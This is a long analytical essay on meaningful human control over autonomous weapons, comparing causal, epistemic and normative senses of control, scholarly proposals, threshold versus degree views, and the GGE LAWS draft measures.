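| No | No | Yes | A baker lives under the protection of a carefully run missile-defence battery that she has never heard of |
| No | No | No | The same baker is at work when a forgotten mine explodes in the next valley |

The officer in the second row has some normative control. If the crew had surrendered before the launch, the officer would have known and held fire. Anyone who knows what her weapon will do and can withhold it can respond to every reason she has come across so far, so she lacks normative control only over reasons that arise later.

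### Is each sense necessary?

At least one person must have causal control of a weapon for it to be under control. The sailor is the best apparent counterexample, because she can predict every shot and approves of them all. But her key is disconnected, so the gun would fire even if she changed her mind about a target. The gun is under control because other people supervise it. If their keys were disconnected too, nobody would control it, however well it behaved.

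A person's control need not be over the final shot to be morally substantive. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, criticised the widespread belief that human control over the "trigger pull" would remove the risks of autonomous weapons. Its analysis of recent battlefield experience suggested that controlling only the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately.

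The recruit's case shows why epistemic control is necessary. She does the same thing in the third and fourth rows, and she would not notice if a faulty sensor replaced the planners. In the third row, all the care taken over the strikes comes from the planners, who know what they are approving.

Suppose instead that nobody has this knowledge. An army captures a crate of enemy munitions and launches one without testing it. The munition breaks off its attack when a crew surrenders, because its makers built it to do so. It responds to an important reason, but the soldiers who launched it gambled with the crew's lives. They needed to know what the munition would do, though they did not need an engineer's understanding of it.

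Normative control is harder to defend as a separate requirement. A shell in flight cannot respond to a surrender either, yet most people would say the gunner controls her gun. If so, the officer, who also knew the risk and chose to take it, may seem to be in control too.

The difference is how long each weapon flies without its operator being able to intervene. If crews surrender at random at a rate of 0.02 per hour, the chance of a surrender is about one in 6,000 during a shell's 30-second flight and about one in 17 during a munition's three-hour flight. The gunner's shell does not need to respond to a surrender, because one almost never happens in time, but the officer's munition does. So normative control seems necessary for any important reason, such as a surrender, that has a realistic chance of arising while the weapon can still act.

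### Getting the right result by luck

Even when all three senses are present, control may not be morally substantive if they are unconnected. Suppose a clinic next to the radar empties at dusk. The officer has read this in the file, but she launches at dusk only because her shift is ending. The munition destroys the radar and no patients are hurt. She triggered the strike, she knew what it would do, and the result was what her reasons supported.

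The good result was luck, though, because she would still have launched at dusk if the clinic had emptied at midnight. Her knowledge of the clinic played no part in what she did. The definition of normative control therefore requires that the weapon would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different.

Donald Davidson described a more difficult case in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief cause him to let go, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that a person's reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and despaired of spelling out what that way is. Philosophers call cases like this deviant causal chains.

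The officer could be in the climber's position. A patrol has just reported that the radar's crew is still fighting, so she has good reason to attack. She rereads the file before deciding, and the thought of killing the crew makes her hand jerk onto the launch key. If the patrol had reported a surrender, she would not have been thinking about killing anyone, and her hand would have stayed still. The launch therefore depends on her reasons, she knows what the key does, and she presses it. But she does not control the launch, because she has not decided to launch.

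In 1979 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed solving this problem by requiring that the details of an intentional action depend on the details of the intention. The officer's jerk fails this test. If she had wanted to wait ten minutes for an ambulance to leave, her hand would have jerked anyway, because one frightening thought caused the movement and nothing else she might have considered could affect it. The strike must therefore vary with the timing, target and conditions she chooses, in addition to being something that would not have happened if one reason had been different.

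Peacocke worried about a further case, in which a scientist reads someone's intentions and makes her body move exactly as she intends. The movements still seem to be the scientist's doing. This is less of a problem for weapons than for bodies, because commanders have always worked through people who could refuse. If a technician relays the officer's commands only when he agrees with them, the officer shares control with him.

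Luck can also enter after a deliberate launch. Davidson credits Daniel Bennett with the example of a man who shoots at someone and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the victim to death. Similarly, a munition with a broken fin might fall 300 metres short of a radar and start a rockslide that buries the radar. The officer who launched it wanted the radar destroyed and rightly expected that it would be, but she did not know where the munition would explode. If a school had stood there, she would have destroyed it. She has to know how the munition will bring about the result, at least to the extent that other people could be hurt in the process.

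In a more ordinary case, the three senses of control are split among different people. An analyst knows that refugees have moved in beside the radar, an officer has a working abort key, and a lawyer would advise the officer to use it. If they don't communicate, the munition strikes, even though an inspector would find good intelligence, a working key and sound legal advice.

Morally substantive control therefore seems to require all three senses, connected so that people's knowledge shapes their decisions and those decisions shape what the weapon does.

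### Other lists of conditions

Horowitz and Scharre proposed three elements of meaningful human control in 2015. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third is that the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively.

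The word "conscious" excludes the officer whose hand jerked, and the third element adds preparation, which the three senses presuppose. But Horowitz and Scharre's list is mostly about knowledge, and it applies to the decision at the time someone makes it. An officer who lawfully launches a well-tested munition over a well-surveyed valley could satisfy every element, even if the munition later dives on a crew that has surrendered. Horowitz and Scharre might accept this, since they wanted a standard that ordinary weapons could meet. Their standard is reasonable for a missile that flies for two minutes but weak for a munition that searches for hours.

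Amoroso and Tamburrini begin by identifying three roles for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", she secures the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

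The fail-safe role requires causal and epistemic control in time to intervene. The accountability role requires a person who knew enough and could have acted differently. The third role requires a human to make the moral judgement, which none of the three senses includes. A machine might respond to every human reason that bears on an attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object if the machine did the judging. The officer's munition makes no moral judgements, and in the third hour no person judges the particular attack either, so nobody fills this role.

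They also rank weapons by five levels of human control:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at activation, with no further human involvement.

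The default requirement is one of the first two levels, with exceptions written as specific rules. The levels describe who does what, which is mainly a matter of causal control. A recruit who approves every target without looking at it is on the third level and ranks above a supervisor on the fourth who knows the area and follows every flight. But the recruit would perform none of the three roles well, so the roles are a better guide than the levels.

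Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider AI systems in general. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need to do this reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
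- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available actions and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires.

The first two are close to causal and epistemic control. Self-control is an additional condition that rules out operators who are exhausted or whose job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. It also explains what went wrong when the officer's hand jerked. Sterz and colleagues say that a factory worker has self-control when he slams a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, though they admit that some people would deny that he made a decision. Neither the worker nor the officer deliberated, but the worker would probably have reacted differently if the robot had been moving safely away, while the officer's hand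 would have jerked despite almost any change in her situation.

The fourth condition, that the person wants to prevent harm, takes the place of normative control. If someone also has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent harm, the system's effects will usually respond to the reasons against causing it, so normative control follows from the four conditions and need not be listed separately. However, this works only while the person has causal power. The officer meets all four conditions when she launches a munition without a data link, but she loses causal power immediately afterwards. From then on, only the munition could respond to a surrender.

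Their list of things that help or hinder oversight is also useful to weapons designers. It includes five technical features, such as stop buttons and understandable software, but none of them improves an operator's self-control or intentions. Those depend on training, rest, motivation and job design. Some measures can backfire. An operator who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may stop overriding it.

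Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she meets the first three conditions. Responsibility alone is not enough. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and marks down applicants of colour is fully responsible for what he does, but his oversight is ineffective because he lacks fitting intentions.

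The "only if" part is less convincing as an account of blame. A doctor who never read the warning about oxygen lacked epistemic access, and a drunk driver lacks self-control, but most people blame both. Sterz and colleagues could answer that both met the conditions earlier, when the doctor could have read the warning and the driver could have stayed sober. They also caution against treating their definition as a model for the law.

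The use of "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms is harder to accept, because a ruthless officer can have a great deal of control over his weapon. Having control doesn't require fitting intentions, although using it well does.

Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, gives a more recent list of five criteria for meaningful or effective control: information about and understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring with the possibility of intervention, effective means of intervening, and the attribution of responsibility. The first two are epistemic, and the next two combine causal control with the knowledge needed to use it. None directly requires a weapon to respond to human reasons, although someone who monitors it and can intervene may make it do so.

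### Two sceptical arguments

These proposals differ so much that they may not describe the same thing. Scott Robbins's *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023) finds that people use the phrase "meaningful human control" in many incompatible ways. *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a research paper written during an internship at the Finnish organisation SaferGlobe, lists the phrase among the disputed terms that had stalled the Geneva talks.

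Some of the disagreement disappears once people say which sense they mean. Someone who says that a reflexive button-presser has control may mean causal control, while someone who denies it may mean epistemic control. But part of Robbins's point still holds. A munition that does not carry out an order to attack near a hospital is under more control if control means responding to the right reasons, and under less if it means obeying the operator. A rule cannot maximize both, so whoever writes it has to choose whose control to protect.

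In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Jovana Davidovic (2023) argues that people often call for control without saying what it is for, and that different purposes require different arrangements. She identifies five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability.

Her argument affects the answer above because the kind of control needed depends on its purpose. If the only purpose is safety, a battery that defends a town against missiles may do best when nobody can veto its shots. Engineers need to know how it performs and a commander needs to decide when to switch it on, but an operator at the screen might only make mistakes. If the purpose is accountability, at least one identifiable person must have known enough and been able to act. If the purpose is dignity, someone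 may have to consider the individual who is about to die, and even an excellent survey of a valley cannot replace that. Democratic consent requires legislators to know what their army's weapons do and to be able to forbid them.

Davidovic is right that no single arrangement serves all these purposes, but most of them still require people who know what is happening, can change it and can act on their reasons. The purpose mainly determines who those people are and when they must be able to act. Safety is the exception, because someone who cared only about the number of wrongful deaths would have no objection in principle to faultless machines that nobody controlled. The claim that all three senses are necessary depends on the assumption that a strike should also reflect a human judgement, so anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the claim.

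### What the Geneva measures would secure

Governments have had to turn these ideas into practical measures. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, states "should ensure" judgement and control by various means. The draft also includes measures for a weapon's whole life cycle and for accountability. Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so the table identifies the measures by their content.

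| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it mainly secures |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Epistemic control, because fewer things can happen, and some causal control, because people set the limits |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | Causal control, because people's settings stay in force |
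| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or similar mechanisms | Causal control, if a person can deactivate the weapon |
| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Epistemic control, and normative control over one reason, sparing civilians |
| Maintain a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations and regard for ethics | Normative control, through the people who use the weapon |
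| Review the legality of new weapons and of significant modifications | Normative control, before use |
| Test the weapon realistically, train its operators and give them understandable interfaces | Epistemic control |
| Reduce unintended bias, including in data sets | Normative control, because the weapon is less likely to respond to the wrong features |
| Reduce automation bias | The connection between what operators know and what they decide |
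| Investigate incidents that may have broken the law | Control over later strikes |

All three senses appear, and the measure on automation bias protects a connection between them. The second measure also supports epistemic control, because an officer's knowledge of her settings would soon be out of date if the munition could change them.

But the draft has a large gap. Suppose the officer serves in a responsible chain of command, a lawyer has assessed the mission, and she has limited her munition, which has no data link, to two types of military radar, one valley, three hours and one attack. The munition cannot change these settings, and it destroys itself when the time runs out. She has then taken all the measures in the first five rows, but the munition will still dive on a crew that surrenders in the second hour.

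The words "and/or" create much of this gap because they let the draft accept a self-destruct timer in place of a way to deactivate the munition. Only deactivation gives anyone control after launch, since a person can use it to respond to a surrender, a ceasefire or an ambulance. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close part of the gap, but it would rule out munitions that operate without a link, which some armies want because an enemy can jam radio signals. A compromise would be to allow a timer instead of a link only for flights so short that important new reasons to call off the attack are unlikely to arise.

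The wording kept changing until the group adopted its report in September 2026. On the last day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep two measures still in the text. One would allow only a person to change a weapon's targets and mission settings, and the other would require a way to switch the weapon off or make it harmless. The day before, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair had explained that the text now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. With either word, someone must still decide how large a change a weapon may make on its own, and the answer may depend on the location, since moving a boundary by 200 metres may be immaterial in a desert but very important in a town.

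The adopted characterisation of these weapons, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, is purely causal. It covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Whether a weapon meets this description does not depend on what the operator knows or what the weapon responds to. That is sensible for a definition, because an operator's knowledge does not change what kind of weapon a munition is, but it leaves the measures alone to secure knowledge and responsiveness.

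Human Rights Watch also recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control". When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he spoke of "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. In that order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement. A government could argue that a munition's guidance system supplies the control, as long as a person exercised judgement at some point before launch.

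## Whether control has a threshold or comes in degrees

Control over weapons seems to come in degrees. An officer may know a lot or a little about the area she sends a munition into, and she may have 40 seconds or 40 minutes to abort the attack. Her munition may respond to most of the reasons for sparing a target or to hardly any. But people also speak of weapons as either under human control or not, and a ban on weapons without human control depends on this distinction because it must classify every weapon as allowed or forbidden.

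Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) says that people had mainly used the phrase for a threshold of control they considered necessary, while leaving its content open to encourage agreement.

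The two views lead to different advice. If control is all or nothing, a weapon just below the threshold fails as completely as one that nobody controls, and improving a weapon that already passes adds no control. If control comes in degrees, every improvement adds some, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

### Inside the circle

A middle position borrows an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argued that people can be moral equals although their moral capacities vary, because equality rests on a "range property", which something has fully once a varying quantity falls within certain limits. For example, points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre but are all equally inside it.

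Control could work in the same way. Officers would differ in what they know and how quickly they can intervene, but everyone above a certain minimum would have control, and to the same degree.

A minimum standard for control can be reasonable even if its exact value is somewhat arbitrary, as with a speed limit. Suppose a rule requires that an operator have at least 60 seconds to veto an attack. Choosing 60 seconds over 59 or 61 is arbitrary, but there is good reason to choose 60 over 2.

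Sometimes we can use facts about the operator and the weapon to decide where to set a threshold. Suppose an operator needs 24 seconds on average to notice a problem, understand it, decide and send an order, and that her times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the weapon gives her 20 seconds, she will be in time for about 21% of the attacks she wants to stop. With 30 seconds the figure is 88%, and with 40 it is over 99%. Extra time helps a lot at first but hardly at all beyond 40 seconds, so a minimum of 35 or 40 seconds is easy to defend, even though her chance of acting in time doesn't jump at any particular second.

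Ignoring differences in control above the threshold is harder to justify. The philosopher Ian Carter argues that respect for people requires us not to pry into how capable someone is once she has passed the minimum, but we don't owe munitions that kind of respect. If two munitions both pass but one gives its operator twice as long to intervene for the same price, an army should buy that one. An army can therefore use a range property to decide which weapons it may use, but not which of them it should prefer.

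### Degrees of reasons-responsiveness

Philosophers have had a similar debate about responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as having a threshold, although they accept that blame comes in degrees. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) argue that responsibility itself comes in degrees. They imagine two friends who each fail to collect you from the airport as promised. Marcia has serious depression and could not get herself off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, so both pass Fischer and Ravizza's threshold, but Thomas seems more responsible.

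Coates and Swenson explain this by asking how different the circumstances would have to be before each friend acted on a good enough reason to go out. A slightly duller film might have been enough for Thomas, whereas Marcia would have needed the fire or the million dollars. A person reacts less to reasons when a greater change is required.

People also differ in which reasons they recognise. In another example, 14-year-old Alexandra and 37-year-old Davis each rob a shop, and neither would have done it if they had noticed a security camera. They react to reasons equally readily, but Alexandra is less responsible because she understands fewer of the moral reasons against robbery, and understands them less consistently.

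The same approach can distinguish between munitions. Suppose one breaks off its attack when it receives an ordinary radio message of surrender, and another does so only if the target's crew transmits a 12-digit code that almost no enemy knows. Both would pass a test that requires only one possible situation in which the weapon responds. A measure of degree would give the second a very low score, because a crew would be very unlikely to know the code.

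But this measure also depends on how easily a reason could have arisen, which may have nothing to do with the weapon. A munition over an empty sea would count as less responsive than an identical one over a town, simply because reasons to stop are rarer at sea. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, suggests a repair that uses a ratio. Applied to weapons, it would be

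$$\frac{\text{distance to the nearest situation with a reason to stop}}{\text{distance to the nearest such situation in which the weapon stops}}.$$

"Distance" here means how much a situation differs from the actual one. The ratio is 1 if the weapon would stop in the nearest situation that gives it a reason to, and it approaches 0 as the circumstances needed to stop it become more far-fetched. We can often say that one situation is more far-fetched than another, but rarely that it is four times as far-fetched. Testers would probably do better to put a weapon in many realistic situations that give it a reason to stop and count how often it does.

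Kaiserman himself prefers to look at an action's actual causes. On his account, an action is free to the extent that its causes were reasons for it and the *absence* of reasons against it. This helps explain the difference between an alert supervisor who never presses her abort key and one who is asleep beside hers. Neither does anything, but their strikes have different causes. The absence of any report of surrender helps cause the alert supervisor's strike, because such a report would have led her to press the key. It does not help cause the other strike, because the second supervisor would have slept through the report.

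*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) also treats control as a continuum. Ratti uses "epistemic control" to mean scientists' control over their own research, which is broader than an officer's knowledge of her weapon. He adapts the tracking and tracing conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for weapons. In his version, a scientific method must respond to the standards of its field, and scientists must be able to trace how it reached its result. The more fully a method meets these conditions, the more control scientists have. For example, psychiatrists can trace a result more easily if they chose what the software measures in a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, than if the software generated its own measures.

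Ratti finds it unclear whether the original account allows control to come in degrees. His own account does not say how much control is enough. This omission matters more in war than in science, because other laboratories can check a doubtful result before anyone relies on it, while an officer has to decide whether to launch.

### Sharkey's levels and Crootof's floor

The roboticist Noel Sharkey combines a scale with a cut-off. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, judges each of the five levels of supervision that Amoroso and Tamburrini later adapted:

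| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a program's list of targets | Acceptable if she really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's choice | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases the cut-off on psychology. Fast, automatic thinking tends to accept suggestions, suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone notices the wolf hunting his goats. Slower deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when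 the recommendation was wrong. He adds that level 4 undermines the law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.

So there is a reason for the cut-off, but it may be in the wrong place. An operator at level 3 who has an hour, her own photographs and real freedom to refuse could deliberate more than an operator at level 2 who has ten seconds to pick from a list. Sharkey warns that people may simply take the top item on a ranked list. If the aim is deliberation, a rule should require it and treat the levels as rough evidence of it.

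He also lists five necessary conditions for meaningful control, including "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when the attack begins. Full awareness is an odd minimum, since nobody could have more. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof had already pointed out, in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), that an earlier version of these conditions would outlaw many existing weapons. She quotes Horowitz and Scharre's remark that people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

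Crootof thinks a well-informed person who approves everything a weapon does clearly has meaningful control, and someone who presses a button reflexively clearly lacks it. Many cases between these two are unclear. In cyber defence, for example, waiting for a human to approve every action could be dangerous.

She considers this vagueness useful, because states can often agree on a principle before they agree on what it requires. They endorsed a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. The existing ban on indiscriminate weapons is similarly vague. When campaigners argued that it already covered anti-personnel mines, the United States replied that it did not cover mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.

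The "floor" in Crootof's title refers to the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, rather than to a minimum amount of control. She argues against interpreting meaningful human control in a way that weakens these protections. For example, if a commander has to choose between a piloted bomber and a precision-guided munition that may endanger fewer people on both sides, a rule about control should not force the commander to send the bomber.

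In practice, this minimum standard of safety limits how much control the law can demand when more control would mean more deaths. That limit is persuasive when the difference in risk is large. But Crootof would reject any definition that puts control ahead of reducing the risk to soldiers and civilians. Taken literally, this rules out accepting even a tiny extra risk so that a human makes the decision to kill. People who object to machines making that decision may think such a risk is worth accepting.

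### Combining three scores

Anyone who measures control in degrees has to decide how to combine the three senses. Suppose an inspector scores each from 0 to 1. In the first case, an operator fires every shot herself and works for planners who choose targets carefully, but she knows very little about what she is shooting at. In the second, an officer has an unreliable data link, a reasonable survey of the area and a munition that responds to many of the relevant reasons.

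| | Causal | Epistemic | Normative | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Case two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.216 |

The average favours case one, while the minimum and the product favour case two.

Averaging means assuming that a gain in one sense can make up for an equal loss in any other. If the operator in case one knew nothing at all, her average would still be 0.63, higher than the officer's. The inspector could give knowledge more weight, but if the other two senses had equal weights, knowledge would need about 47% of the total weight before case two came out ahead.

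Taking the minimum assumes no such trade is possible. If engineers gave the officer in case two a perfect data link, her score would stay at 0.6, because neither her knowledge nor her munition's responsiveness would improve.

With the product, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a zero in any score makes the total zero. The product also shows where an improvement would help most. In case one, adding 0.1 to the epistemic score raises the product from 0.18 to 0.27, while adding 0.1 to the normative score raises it only to 0.20. But the products of the two cases are close. If the operator's epistemic score were 0.25 instead of 0.2, case one would have the higher product, and no inspector can measure knowledge precisely enough to tell those scores apart.

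If all three senses are necessary, averaging the scores is the wrong rule, because high scores in two senses can offset the complete absence of the third. It might be better to set a separate minimum for each sense and compare only the weapons that meet all three. With a minimum of 0.3 for each sense, case two passes and case one fails. With 0.15 both pass, and with 0.7 neither does, so most of the argument would be about where to set the minimums.

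None of these rules measures whether the three senses of control are connected, so an analyst, an officer and a lawyer could together get perfect scores without ever speaking to one another.

### How law turns degrees into lines

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 sets separate minimums of this kind. Cluster munitions scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The United Nations text covers munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. But it exempts a munition that has all of these features, as listed in the ICRC's *Cluster munitions*:

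- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains that a munition with only four of the five characteristics required for exemption is still a cluster munition. A manufacturer therefore cannot make up for a missing self-destruction mechanism by using only two submunitions.

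The exemption is meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Both dangers come in degrees, and a munition with nine submunitions is not much safer than one with ten. However, inspectors can count and weigh submunitions without agreeing on how indiscriminate a weapon is. The drawback of such clear limits is that manufacturers can design weapons that only just qualify.

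The third feature, that submunitions find their own targets, counts in a weapon's favour. In the Geneva talks, the same ability is a cause for concern. This ability makes an explosion less likely to hit everything in an area, but it also means that no person chooses which object is hit.

The law can also set more than one threshold. In 1867 a Scottish judge invited a jury to convict a man of culpable homicide instead of murder, because his state of mind reduced his guilt without excusing him. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly create a middle category, such as weapons that militaries may use only at sea.

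In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone specifies what it means in practice, and proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easy to quantify, but the same limit can leave very different chances of an important change in different places. A 30-minute limit on flights would leave about a 5% chance in a quiet valley with 0.1 important changes per hour, but a 39% chance in a town with one per hour.

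A treaty could instead fix the acceptable chance of a change at 5%. That would allow a flight of about 31 minutes in the valley and 3 minutes in the town. Everyone would have to meet the same minimum, but the flight time it allowed would depend on the place. The weakness of this rule is that someone has to estimate the rate of change, usually the army that wants to launch.

### "Context-appropriate" control

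The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 limits duration, area and number of engagements but gives no figures. Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The right amount of control is therefore whatever compliance requires in the circumstances. Like the "appropriate levels" of judgement in the American directive, this wording lets a government argue that a very accurate weapon needs hardly any control. Crootof notes that Article 36 had preferred "meaningful" partly for this reason, since the word is general and not specific to a context.

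The best argument for a fixed minimum is that armies would otherwise decide for themselves how much control is enough, often under pressure. Fear of losing a battle makes it easy to believe that the situation calls for less control. Outsiders can also check compliance with a fixed limit, such as a maximum flight time of 30 minutes for a munition, far more easily than they can check whether a commander had an appropriate amount of control.

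The best argument for a variable minimum is that no single figure suits every weapon. A rule that gave every operator five minutes to consider each shot would make a battery useless against missiles that arrive in 40 seconds. A minimum short enough for the battery would offer little protection to people living under a munition that searches a town for hours. Fixed figures may also go out of date as sensors and data links improve.

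These arguments apply to different parts of control, so a treaty could set some minimums that are fixed and others that vary with context. It seems inexcusable in any context for an officer to launch a munition without knowing what it will attack, where it will search and for how long, so a treaty could require that knowledge everywhere. Limits on the time allowed for a veto and the length of a flight could vary if governments published the assumptions behind them. If an army assumed that civilians enter a valley only once every ten hours, aid workers who drive through it every morning could then show that the figure was wrong.
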